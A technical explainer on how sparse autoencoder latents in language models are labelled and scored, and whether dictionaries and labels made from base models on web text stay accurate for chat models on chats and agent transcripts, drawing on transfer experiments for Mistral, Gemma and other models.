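# Sparse autoencoder labels on web text, chat and agent transcripts

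## What a latent is and how it gets its label

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a language model to break the model's internal state into parts that a person can name. Each part is called a latent, and the whole set is called a dictionary. Dictionaries range from a few thousand latents to many millions, too many to name by hand. Instead, a second language model reads text on which a latent is active and writes a short description, called the latent's label.

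Latents are usually labeled using web text, meaning the web pages, books and code that go into pretraining, as in the Pile, a public collection of such documents. But people also want to use the labels to understand what a deployed assistant is doing. That assistant has been trained further since pretraining and mostly processes chats, instructions and tool output, so a label may or may not still be accurate. How it could fail depends on how a latent works mechanically and what evidence its label is based on.

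### From activations to latents

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Successive layers add to this list, and the running total is the residual stream. Its values at one layer and one token are the model's activations there, a vector $x$ with $d$ entries. Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of text, which makes them hard to name. SAEs are based on the hypothesis that the units that can be named are directions in activation space, that there are many more than $d$ of them, and that only a few are active on any given token.

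An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. In the plain version from which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, start,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The vector $z$ has $n$ entries, one per latent, and $n$ is usually far larger than $d$. To compute entry $i$, the encoder subtracts a constant vector from the activations and takes the dot product of the result with latent $i$'s reading direction, which is row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$. It then adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. If the result is positive, the latent fires with that strength. The decoder multiplies each latent's writing direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by the latent's strength and adds the products to get $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of the activations.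 Training minimises the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty on the size of $z$, so that most entries end up at zero.

Newer dictionaries control sparsity more directly. Gao and colleagues use TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and zeroes the rest. The other common rule, JumpReLU, comes from *Jumping Ahead* (2024) and gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. It leaves values above the threshold unchanged and zeroes those below it. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same formula. BatchTopK is a hybrid that keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens during training. After training, it becomes a JumpReLU dictionary with a single threshold for all latents, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) explains.

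L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Under TopK, L0 equals $k$ on any text, including text that none of the latents fit well, so a steady L0 doesn't show that the latents fit. Under a learned threshold, L0 can drift. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), noise added before the threshold during training lowered one dictionary's L0 to 122, against a target of 256. A new kind of text could also change L0, because anything that shifts the encoder's values relative to the thresholds changes how many latents fire.

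Two further numbers describe how good the copy is. Unexplained variance compares the dictionary's error with the error of always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Explained variance is one minus this. Loss recovered asks how well the model still predicts the next token when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ inside it. With $L$ for the model's prediction loss,

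$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream wrecks a model so thoroughly that almost any copy looks good beside it. Gao and colleagues give a striking case: their 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss on this measure, yet GPT-4 with the copy substituted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Both measures are also averages over the tokens of some particular text, so a good figure on the Pile has to be earned again on chats. And neither involves labels at all. A dictionary can rebuild activations very well while half its labels are wrong.

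### How a label gets written and scored

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a labelling pipeline that several later papers reuse in whole or in part. They ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a web-text corpus, through the model and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which it fired, noted how strongly it fired on each, and prompted Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to write a short description of the pattern.

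A label's score measures how well a language model can use it to predict where the latent fires in a fresh mix of excerpts, without seeing the activations. In detection scoring, the model predicts which excerpts make the latent fire. In fuzzing, it sees excerpts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the latent fires on them. Simulation, an older and much more expensive method, has the model predict how strongly the latent fires at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the median label scored 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 for a randomly assigned label. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.63. The typical label is therefore only a fair guide even on the kind of text it came from, and any drop in score on chats should be compared with that baseline.

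Labelling in 2026 works much the same way. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, showed a small Gemini model ten documents per latent and asked for a label of at most 20 words. They scored the label by having the model guess how strongly the latent fired on each of 50 documents. Some newer systems compare several labels or revise them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had an agent propose competing labels and test them on prompts written for that purpose, and they report sharper labels than a single attempt gives. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, repeatedly revised labels for 100 latents, which raised the score from 82.1% to 91.4%. Their score combines the share of matching prompts that fire the latent with the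 share of near-miss prompts that don't.

Detection is a yes-or-no prediction, so it can be scored by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the label's predicted firings that really happen, recall is the share of real firings that the label predicts, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$. Gao and colleagues recount a case from earlier work in which a unit fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label that covers every "stop" still earns a high score. In an example with invented numbers, 50 of 1,000 held-out excerpts contain "stop". The unit fires on 25 excerpts, and 20 of those are among the 50 (the other five contain "can't quit"). Precision is 20/50, or 0.40, recall is 20/25, or 0.80, and F1 is 0.53.

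In 1,000 excerpts from chats about travel, 200 might contain "stop" because people ask about bus stops. If the unit again fires on 25 excerpts, 20 of them with the word, recall is still 0.80, but precision falls to 0.10 and F1 to 0.18. The unit and the label are the same, so the drop comes only from the different mix of text.

These figures switch roles when someone uses the latent as a detector. The label's precision becomes the detector's recall, which is the share of excerpts matching the label that the latent catches. In the first set, this is 20 out of 50. If the label is too broad, the detector therefore misses some of what the label describes. Dugan and colleagues regard overly broad labels as a systematic product of current pipelines. In an informal check, they had language models turn some of their labels into search patterns. About half the labels matched their latents almost perfectly,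 and the other half were too broad to varying degrees.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured the misses without using labels. They showed a language model a latent's top excerpts, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many made the latent fire. Among 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new excerpts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. That share is not alarming, but they had already dropped latents that were rare or needed long contexts, which they say may have left them with the simpler ones.

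### What the top examples leave out

Many pipelines show the labelling model only the excerpts from a corpus on which a latent fires most strongly, so the label can miss both weaker activations and kinds of text the corpus lacks. Suppose a latent fires with strength 12 on its ten best excerpts in the Pile and with strength 3 on thousands of others. The label is based only on those ten, even if the latent would fire with strength 30 on some kind of text that the Pile doesn't contain.

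Paulo and colleagues show that the choice of excerpts can change a latent's label. From top excerpts alone, one latent got a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. Excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths showed that it also fires on "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and the wider label raised detection accuracy from 0.74 to 0.93. But sampling the whole range made another latent's label worse. Its top excerpts gave a good label about food and leftovers (0.89), while the wider sample gave a vague one about prepositions and possession (0.54). Several papers take a fixed number of excerpts from each tenth of the range, including *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), which used 40 excerpts from the Pile or FineWeb, another web corpus.

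No sampling scheme can fix the second cut, because the missing text isn't in the corpus. Dugan and colleagues describe a latent that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the corpus follows "Hello", the label will be "Tom", and it will score perfectly on held-out text from the same corpus. Even two web corpora can differ in how many latents they activate. On RedPajama-v2, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the latents in their 131,000-latent dictionary never fired in 10 million tokens. On the Pile, which is closer to the dictionary's training text, the figure was 1%. The latents that did fire got about equally good labels on either corpus.

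The best-known demonstration that a neuron's apparent meaning can change between corpora predates SAEs for language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 of the language model BERT in each of several corpora. In questions from the website Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs; in Wikipedia passages, they were mostly about dated historical events; and in novels, they were about something else. Across 25 neurons and four corpora, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, and every pattern looked convincing on its own. The neurons were read from a summary of the whole sentence, and random directions showed the same effect. SAE latents might be more consistent, since sparsity is supposed to isolate single concepts, but a clean pattern in one corpus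 is still weak evidence about the next.

### What fires a latent and what a latent does

The encoder determines which text makes a latent fire. When a latent fires, it also writes to the residual stream, and later layers act on what it writes. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue that a label should describe both the text that fires the latent (input-side) and the latent's effect on the model's predictions (output-side).

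They make output-side labels in two ways. Vocabulary projection takes the writing direction $v_i$ and multiplies it by the model's unembedding matrix $W_U$, the last step that turns activations into a score for each possible next token:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_i)$$

A language model writes the label from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Alternatively, one can force the latent to a high value on a few dozen prompts and list the tokens whose scores change most.

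The input and output sides also have different tests. On the input side, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The label passes if the first five activate the latent more on average, which makes this test easy to pass. On the output side, the model under study generates one text with the latent turned up and one for each of two random latents turned up, and a judge must pick the text that fits the label. A judge who guessed would be right one time in three. Input-side labels generally did better on the first test and output-side labels on the second, often by a wide margin. Combinations of the two usually did best on both.

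Two studies found that a latent's input and output labels agree less than half the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared both labels by hand for 100 latents from Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. The labels were similar in 41% of cases, different but related in 46%, and not clearly related in 13%. Liu and colleagues studied 215 latents whose labels had passed tests on both the input and output sides, and found that 70.7% had different meanings on the two sides. One latent fires on tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". Another fires on the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". The studies used different criteria, so their exact percentages shouldn't be compared. Public collections of labels tend to describe the input side, which makes them a poor basis for claims about behaviour.

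Vocabulary projection needs no corpus, so a change of text doesn't affect its labels. But changing the model can make them inaccurate, because further training may alter $W_U$ and every layer before it.

### A change of text and a change of model

The invented request "Delete the old log files in the backup folder" might appear in web text in the middle of a system administrator's manual.

In a chat, the same nine words sit inside a template, the fixed markup that marks who is speaking. A special token opens the user's turn, followed by a word for the role, the request, and a token that closes the turn. Another token then opens the model's turn, and the model continues the text from there.

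An agent transcript is longer and more mixed. It opens with instructions and a description of the available tools, including one that deletes files. The request follows, then the model's reasoning about which files count as old, a call to a listing tool in a structured format, forty file names with sizes and dates, a second call that deletes the old files, and a closing message. A latent labeled "instructions for deleting files" might fire on the tool description, the request, the reasoning, the deletion call, or all four, and someone monitoring the agent mainly cares about the deletion call.

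Moving from the manual to the transcript changes the text and usually the model too, because agents run on chat models, which have had instruction or safety training, while many dictionaries come from base models, which have had only pretraining. Neither change alters a latent's reading and writing directions. New text may produce activations in parts of the space that were rare in the encoder's training data. A new model produces different activations for the same text, and its later layers may respond differently to what a latent writes.

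| | Web text | Chats and agent transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The usual source of dictionaries and labels | Only the text changes |
| Chat model | Only the model changes | Both change; most monitoring happens here |

Comparing the top-left cell with the bottom-right shows the combined effect of changing the model and the corpus, but not how much each contributes. Neuron 221 belongs in the top row because Bolukbasi and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the corpus. The top-right cell is a little artificial for chats, because the base model's training data may never have included the chat template's markers.

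Dugan and colleagues come close to separating the two changes, though their aim was to tell AI-written text from human text. They built three versions of a classifier on latents for Gemma 2 2B. The first used the public Gemma Scope dictionaries unchanged. For the second, they trained the dictionaries further on text from the detection task and left the model alone. For the third, they fine-tuned the model itself to detect AI text and then adapted the dictionaries to it. F1 was 91.4, 92.6 and 97.5 on text like the training data, and 88.9, 92.2 and 76.1 on the benchmark's held-out test set. Adapting the dictionaries to new text helped modestly on both, while changing the model improved F1 on familiar text but lowered it sharply on the held-out set, in line with the fine-tuned model's own failure to generalise. With the original dictionaries, the most predictive latents concerned such things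 as HTML attributes and software licences. After further training on the new text, the top latent fired on the stock phrases chatbots use to decline personal questions. The design transfers to chat training, but the effect sizes may not, because turning a model into a classifier is a harsher change.

### Four ways a label can fail

1. The latent fires on something else. Neuron 221 is the model case: a label about songs is right on Quora and wrong on Wikipedia. Held-out text from the original corpus can't reveal this, and fresh examples from the new text can.

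2. The latent fires more or less often. The label still fits the text on which the latent fires, but the activations have shifted along its reading direction, so that it clears its threshold too easily or hardly ever. A more specific latent may also take over. Tian and colleagues cite work on this effect, known as absorption, in which a latent for mathematics stays silent on algebra because an algebra latent fires instead. For a monitor this means false alarms or misses at a cut-off that worked well on web text.

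3. The latent has another effect. It fires where the label predicts, but turning it up or down doesn't change the output in the expected way. This can be true from the start, as with the "progress" latent, or it can follow from fine-tuning, which changes the layers that act on the latent's output. Only an intervention on the running model will show it.

4. No latent exists for the concept that matters. A dictionary forms latents for what recurs in its training text, and manuals and novels contain few instructions that arrive inside a tool's output. The refusal direction, the difference between a chat model's mean activations on harmful and on harmless requests, is another candidate for a gap. Tests of labels can't catch this failure, because they start from latents that exist. The missing concept ends up in the reconstruction error or spread across latents with other names. Explained variance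 ought to fall, but a concept that appears on one token in ten thousand will barely move an average.

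## Can a base model's dictionary reconstruct a chat model's activations?

Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, and developers fine-tune models far more often than they pretrain them, so it would help if a base model's dictionary worked for every model fine-tuned from it. The simplest check is to run the chat model on some text, pass its activations through the base model's dictionary, and measure the reconstruction by explained variance and loss recovered. For several models the reconstruction is good, sometimes nearly as good as that from a dictionary trained on the chat model itself, but this is weaker evidence about the labels than it seems.

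### Swapping dictionaries on Mistral-7B

In July 2024, interpretability researchers tested this on three pairs of base and chat models: Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B. For each pair, they trained one dictionary on the base model and another on the chat model, using text from the Pile and a middle layer of the residual stream. They then tested each dictionary on the other model's activations. They also had Mistral's chat model answer about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and measured reconstruction separately on the instructions and the answers.

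The table gives their results for Mistral's chat model, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. Added loss is the rise in the model's prediction loss, in nats, when the reconstructed activations replace the real ones.

| Text | Dictionary from | L0 | Loss recovered | Added loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Chat model | 101 | 99.01% | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| The Pile | Base model | 126 | 98.85% | 0.10 | 60.9% |
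| User prompts | Chat model | 95 | 100.9% | −0.08 | 62.6% |
| User prompts | Base model | 147 | 99.95% | 0.00 | 52.3% |
| Model's answers | Chat model | 168 | 97.67% | 0.30 | 54.4% |
| Model's answers | Base model | 190 | 97.42% | 0.33 | 49.7% |

On the Pile, the base dictionary recovers almost as much of the chat model's loss as the chat model's own dictionary does, but it explains eight points less of the variance. It also uses 25 more latents per token. Extra latents usually improve reconstruction, so the gap in explained variance would probably be wider at equal L0. The chat dictionary did worse on the base model, where it recovered 96.82% of the loss and explained 52.6% of the variance, against 98.71% and 68.1% for the base model's own dictionary.

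In the prompt rows, one dictionary appears to improve the model. Chat training teaches a model to write answers but not to predict what users type, so its loss on prompts is already high (3.25), and a slightly wrong reconstruction of its activations can lower that loss by accident. Explained variance is more useful than loss for these rows.

On the answers, the loss figures make both dictionaries look better than they are. The model always picked its most likely next token, so its loss on its own answers was only 0.16, or a typical probability of about 85% per token. Substituting the base dictionary's reconstruction raises the loss to 0.49 and lowers the typical probability to about 61%, which is a lot of damage for a dictionary that scores 97.4%. The chat dictionary does nearly as much damage, lowering the typical probability to 63%.

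In fact, changing the text seems to cost more than changing the model. The chat dictionary's explained variance drops by almost 15 points between the Pile and the model's answers, while swapping dictionaries on the Pile costs about eight. The comparison is rough, since explained variance has a different denominator on each text, and 50 instructions is a small sample. (Work from 2026 splits the loss into a text part and a model part directly.)

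The chat dictionary is also a weak standard to match, because the researchers trained it on the chat model's activations on Pile documents, with no instruction formatting. A base dictionary that does nearly as well on chats is therefore only nearly matching another dictionary trained on web text.

### Outlier tokens

All the figures above exclude tokens with extremely long activation vectors. The researchers scaled Mistral's activations to an average length of 64 and dropped tokens whose activations were longer than 200. Across the three model pairs, the dropped tokens made up 0.05% to 0.22% of the text. In Mistral's chat model, 53% of them were the special token that marks the start of a text and 46% were newlines.

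A dictionary reconstructs another model's outliers poorly. With the outlier tokens put back, the base dictionary's mean squared error on the chat model was 724,350, compared with 1,054 for the chat dictionary. The base dictionary's explained variance fell from 60.9% to 32.2%, but its loss recovered only fell from 98.85% to 98.38%, so checking loss recovered alone would not have revealed the problem.

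The researchers repaired the base dictionary by training it further on the chat model's activations for only 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for the original training. With no tokens filtered out, the repaired dictionary explained 65.4% of the variance, recovered 98.75% of the loss and had an L0 of 86. The tokens used for the repair again came from the Pile. Further training also moves the latents' directions, so the old labels were written for slightly different latents. The researchers didn't measure how far the directions had moved.

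Filtering is easier to defend on web text than on chats. Excluding the start-of-text token of a long document loses little, but chat templates consist largely of special tokens and line breaks, and a monitor may need the activations at those positions.

### When the swap fails

Gemma v1 2B was the only one of the three pairs whose base dictionary didn't transfer to the chat model. The researchers traced the failure to the weights, which differ between the two versions much more than is usual after fine-tuning.

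A follow-up project extended the test to two narrowly fine-tuned models, a Mistral-7B trained further on mathematics and a Gemma v1 2B trained on Python code. The Gemma model started from the chat version, so it was two rounds of fine-tuning away from the base model. The team used existing dictionaries for the two base models and 256,000 tokens of each dictionary's training text.

| | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma v1 2B, Python |
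|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of activations, base and fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| L0 | 83 → 90 | 54 → 85 |
| Added loss | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 4.21 |
| Explained variance | 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.97 → −10.27 |
| Latents that never fired | 0.76% → 0.64% | 48.1% → 0.1% |
| Mean correlation of a latent's activations, before and after | 0.96 | 0.39 |

An explained variance of −10.27 means that the dictionary's error was more than eleven times the error from always guessing the mean activation. Nearly half of the Gemma dictionary's latents never fired on the base model. Almost all of these fired on the fine-tuned model, though the 100 that the team examined fired only weakly. A latent that never fires has no examples to make a label from, so thousands of unlabeled latents would start to appear in the readings after this kind of fine-tuning.

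The last row of the table is the most relevant to labels. For 1,000 latents that fire at ordinary rates, the team measured the correlation between each latent's strength in the base model and in the fine-tuned model across every token. A typical Mistral latent had a correlation of 0.96, which means it fires on almost the same tokens in both models, so a label that was right on this text before fine-tuning should still be right afterwards. Even in the Gemma model, where the reconstruction had collapsed, about 10% of latents had a correlation above 0.8, though the team wasn't sure whether this was meaningful.

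They also compared each latent's vocabulary projection in the two models and got similarities of 0.9996 for Mistral and 0.95 for Gemma. They then withdrew the interpretation that the latent still has the same effect inside the fine-tuned model. Both projections use the same writing direction, so a high similarity shows only that the unembedding matrix hardly changed.

The cosine similarity in the first row takes a few minutes to compute and was an accurate warning sign in both cases. It would be a sensible first check before reusing any dictionary, although two models are too few to set a cut-off.

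### The test on Gemma 2

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, repeated the comparison on a newer and larger model. They trained most of their public dictionaries on Gemma 2 base models, and some on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. To train the chat dictionaries, they wrapped pretraining documents in the chat template's opening and closing markers, and skipped the opening marker's tokens because their activations have such large norms. They then ran both sets of dictionaries on 1,024 answers that the chat model gave to prompts from Gemini 1.0 Ultra's fine-tuning data.

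The base dictionaries added almost as little loss as the chat ones, but the gap in unexplained variance was larger. On user prompts, Lieberum and colleagues saw the same odd result as the Mistral group, that using the base dictionary's reconstruction sometimes lowered the loss, and they explain it the same way. They trained no chat dictionaries for the smaller Gemma 2 2B, but the base ones reconstructed its chat model's activations well on user prompts.

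In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) wanted to remove biological weapons knowledge from the Gemma 2 2B chat model, but only base dictionaries were available. To check whether a base dictionary would work on the chat model, they measured the added loss on 409,000 tokens of OpenWebText and got 0.8631 for the base model and 0.8860 for the chat model. They take the difference of less than 3% as evidence that the dictionary transfers, which seems fair for web text, the only kind of text they tested. But both figures are high. An added loss of 0.86 cuts the typical probability of the correct next token by more than half, so the dictionary's reconstructions are fairly damaging in both models.

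### Why the two measures disagree

Across these tests, the base dictionary appears nearly perfect on the chat model when measured by loss, but appears to miss a noticeable amount when measured by explained variance.

Part of the gap between loss recovered and explained variance comes from scale. For Mistral's chat model on the Pile, the zeroed baseline makes the denominator of loss recovered 10.37 − 1.70 = 8.67 nats, so any realistic difference between two dictionaries looks tiny. From one dictionary to the other, the unrecovered loss rises from 0.99% to 1.15%, an increase of about 16%, and the unexplained variance rises from 30.8% to 39.1%, an increase of 27%. These increases are much closer together than 98.85% loss recovered and 60.9% explained variance suggest. Recent papers such as *Aligned Training* (2026) still use the zeroed baseline.

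Scale can't be the whole explanation, because Lieberum and colleagues plotted added loss without dividing it by anything and still found a smaller gap than in unexplained variance. The two measures also weight errors differently. If $e = \hat{x} - x$ is the error on one token, explained variance depends on its squared length, $\|e\|^2$, whatever its direction. For a small error, the added loss is approximately

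$$\Delta L \approx g^{\top} e + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} H e$$

where $g$ and $H$ are the slope and curvature of the loss with respect to the activations. An error in a direction that later layers ignore costs nothing here, and a short error in a direction they rely on can cost a lot.

Lieberum and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning mostly "re-weights" features the base model already had, and also adds some chat-specific features that matter little for predicting the next token. The base dictionary would miss the new features, which would raise unexplained variance but barely affect the loss. This fits the results. They also tested a simpler explanation, that chat activation vectors are just longer or shorter overall, but rescaling them to the base model's average length didn't help. They didn't examine what the missing variance consists of, so it could also be many small errors in familiar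 latents, with no new features involved.

If the hypothesis is right, it is a problem for monitoring, because a feature that matters little for the average next token can still matter a great deal for the few tokens that determine whether a model refuses a request.

Explained variance has a distortion of its own, because a single direction can carry most of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds a measure that removes this direction first. With $v_1$ for the direction of greatest variance and $P_{\perp} = I - v_1 v_1^{\top}$,

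$$\text{content FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|P_{\perp}(x - \hat{x})\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|P_{\perp}(x - \bar{x})\|^2}$$

FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained. Suppose one direction accounts for 90% of the variance, and a dictionary reconstructs it perfectly but captures only half of everything else. Its explained variance is 95%, but its content FVU is 50%. Something similar may explain Gemma v1 2B's odd baseline in the follow-up project. On the base models, Gemma's dictionary explained 97% of the variance but added 0.51 to the loss, while Mistral's explained only 68% and added 0.15. Explained variance therefore can't be compared across models, and even for a single model it helps to know how much of it comes from one direction.

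### Tests on newer models

Mistral-7B and the early Gemma models are old, and newer models often go through much longer post-training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning and tool use. This could move their activations further from the base model's. Few groups seem to have tested a base model's dictionary, unchanged, on these newer chat models.

*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test, on a diffusion language model called Dream-7B. Unlike most language models, Dream-7B starts from masked tokens and fills them in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,000 latents at six depths in both the base and instruction-tuned versions, then inserted both sets into the instruction-tuned model. At layers 1 to 23, the two sets behaved almost identically, both on ordinary text and while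 the model was answering instructions. At layer 27, the deepest they tested, the base dictionary increased the loss much more than the instruction-tuned dictionary did. They conclude that the base dictionary misses directions at that layer that instruction tuning had made important.

This suggests that the choice of layer matters, and the tests on left-to-right models that found good transfer mostly used middle layers. The agreement at the earlier layers is less impressive for two reasons. Wang and colleagues compute explained variance without subtracting the mean activation, so a dictionary can score higher by reproducing a constant. Also, inserting a dictionary in this model's early layers sometimes lowers the loss, so added loss is a poor guide to how accurately the dictionary reconstructs the activations.

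Pruning makes a model smaller by removing weights, without training it on chats. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) applied dictionaries from the original Gemma 2 2B to a pruned version. In the residual stream, the original dictionaries explained 86.7% of the variance, compared with 88.3% for dictionaries trained on the pruned model. For MLP layer outputs, the figures were 63.1% and 75.0%. Almost all the swaps described here used the residual stream, where dictionaries seem to transfer most easily.

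Changing only the text can worsen reconstruction by more than that. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma Scope with dictionaries trained on a single domain, using the same Gemma 2 models. The specialised dictionaries explained about 15–20% more variance at every level of sparsity and also recovered more of the loss. Lieberum and colleagues found that, across parts of the Pile, their dictionaries added the least loss on formulaic mathematics problems and the most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings, probably because the dictionaries were trained mainly on English text. Chats and tool output are also specialised kinds of text, so a general dictionary would probably reconstruct them less accurately even if fine-tuning had changed nothing in the model.

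Researchers have meanwhile moved from reusing base dictionaries to adapting them. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For each chat model, they further trained the base dictionary on the chat model's own answers to prompts from two public chat collections. Google DeepMind (2025) presents the result as tools for analysing chatbot behaviour. The *Gemma Scope 2* evaluation doesn't measure how well the unadapted base dictionaries reconstruct the chat models' activations, which would be the most useful test here.

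McDougall and colleagues justify this starting point with earlier findings that moving a dictionary from a base model to a chat model preserves both reconstruction quality and the interpretability of the latents. The July 2024 experiments, which they cite, support the reconstruction claim for at least some models, but did not include any scoring of labels.

### Why good reconstruction doesn't show stable meaning

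Both measures depend only on the decoder's total, $\hat{x}$. Different combinations of latents can produce nearly the same total, and they then score nearly the same whether or not their labels are true.

Suppose chat training gives a model a new direction that is active when it is about to decline a request. The base dictionary has no latent for this direction, but the direction happens to lie close to a mixture of three existing latents, labeled "apologies in letters", "terms and conditions" and "medical disclaimers". The encoder activates all three, and the decoder adds them up to reconstruct the activation accurately. Someone reading the labels would conclude that the model was processing text about letters, contracts and medicine. If this happened often, the base dictionary would have a higher L0 on the chat model than on the base model, as it does for Mistral (126 against 95). Other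 causes, such as activations that clear the thresholds more easily, would also produce this difference.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares normal dictionaries with baselines whose writing directions stayed frozen during training. The frozen versions matched the trained ones on prediction loss, even though training never fitted their directions to the model. Their explained variance was much lower, at 0.27 to 0.43 compared with about 0.81 for the trained ones. A large drop in explained variance is therefore a real warning, but a good prediction loss is very weak evidence that the latents mean anything.

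A label can also remain accurate when the size of a latent's activations changes. Farrell and colleagues describe a latent that fires on evolution, natural selection and adaptation, from a dictionary trained on the Gemma v1 2B chat model with OpenWebText. Its highest activation was 2.6 on OpenWebText and 10.88 on a set of biology exam questions. It still fired on the same subject, so a label written from the web text would have been about right. An alarm threshold based on the web text, however, would have been badly off.

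For monitoring, the most serious gap is a rare concept whose absence barely changes the averages, and Mistral's averages could hide many of these. If a concept appears on one token in 10,000 and accounts for a tenth of the variance there, a dictionary that misses it completely loses only 0.001 percentage points of explained variance. If the omission also raises prediction loss by 3 nats on each of those tokens, which is severe, the average loss rises by 0.0003 nats. With Mistral's denominator of 8.67, loss recovered falls by about 0.0035 points. On the Pile, the base and chat dictionaries differed by 8.3 points of explained variance and 0.16 points of loss recovered. Thousands of missing concepts of this size could fit within the first difference, and more than forty within the second. It is equally possible that no concepts are missing and the error is spread thinly over everything the model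 does.

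## Comparing latents on the same text before and after fine-tuning

Reconstruction can stay good even when different latents fire, so a more direct test compares the latents on the same text before and after fine-tuning. The follow-up project did this for Mistral-7B and Gemma v1 2B. Two studies from 2026 made similar comparisons on newer models, and both report large changes. But the set of active latents also changes a lot within a single model when the prompt changes slightly, and neither study measures how much of its result is ordinary variation.

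### Changing the text, then the model

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared six pairs of base and chat models: Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama 3 (3B and 8B) and Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B). For each base model, they trained TopK dictionaries at three depths, roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through the layers. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents, with 100 active on every token. They trained each one on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned web-text corpus. They also trained dictionaries on the chat models, using half a billion tokens from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations.

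They first measured how much variance the base dictionary left unexplained when reconstructing the base model's activations on web text, the base model's activations on chats, and the chat model's activations on chats. Unexplained variance rose by about 5% when only the text changed and by another 2–3% when only the model changed. (These are probably percentage points, though this isn't stated in the paper.) The transferred dictionaries did about 9% worse than the ones trained on the chat models, even though those were trained on only a quarter as many tokens.

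So changing the text degraded the results about twice as much as changing the model, which fits the rougher figures from the 2024 tests on Mistral-7B. The experiment did not include a fourth setting, the chat model on web text, so we can't tell whether the 2–3% degradation from changing the model is general or arises mainly on chats, where the two models behave most differently.

Qwen2.5 was the exception, with little degradation in any setting. Galichin and colleagues suggest that Qwen's base models were pretrained on a lot of conversation, so chats differed less from their training data. They didn't test this, but it is plausible. If so, how well a base dictionary transfers depends partly on the pretraining data.

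### The explained ratio and the intersection ratio

Earlier work attributed the success of transferred dictionaries to the similarity of the two models' activations. Galichin and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete and propose "feature drift", in which fine-tuning mostly reuses the base model's latents but changes when and how strongly they fire. If they are right, labels could become inaccurate after fine-tuning even where reconstruction is excellent, because a label describes when a latent fires.

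To test the idea, they ran 10 million tokens of SlimPajama through both models of each pair and kept only the tokens on which the two activations differed most, defined as a cosine similarity below 0.9 (1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular). The median share of tokens kept was 13.0% in early layers, 17.1% in middle layers and 12.7% in late ones. They then calculated two ratios on these tokens.

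The explained ratio (ER) compares the dictionary's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\|x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\|x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}\|^2}$$

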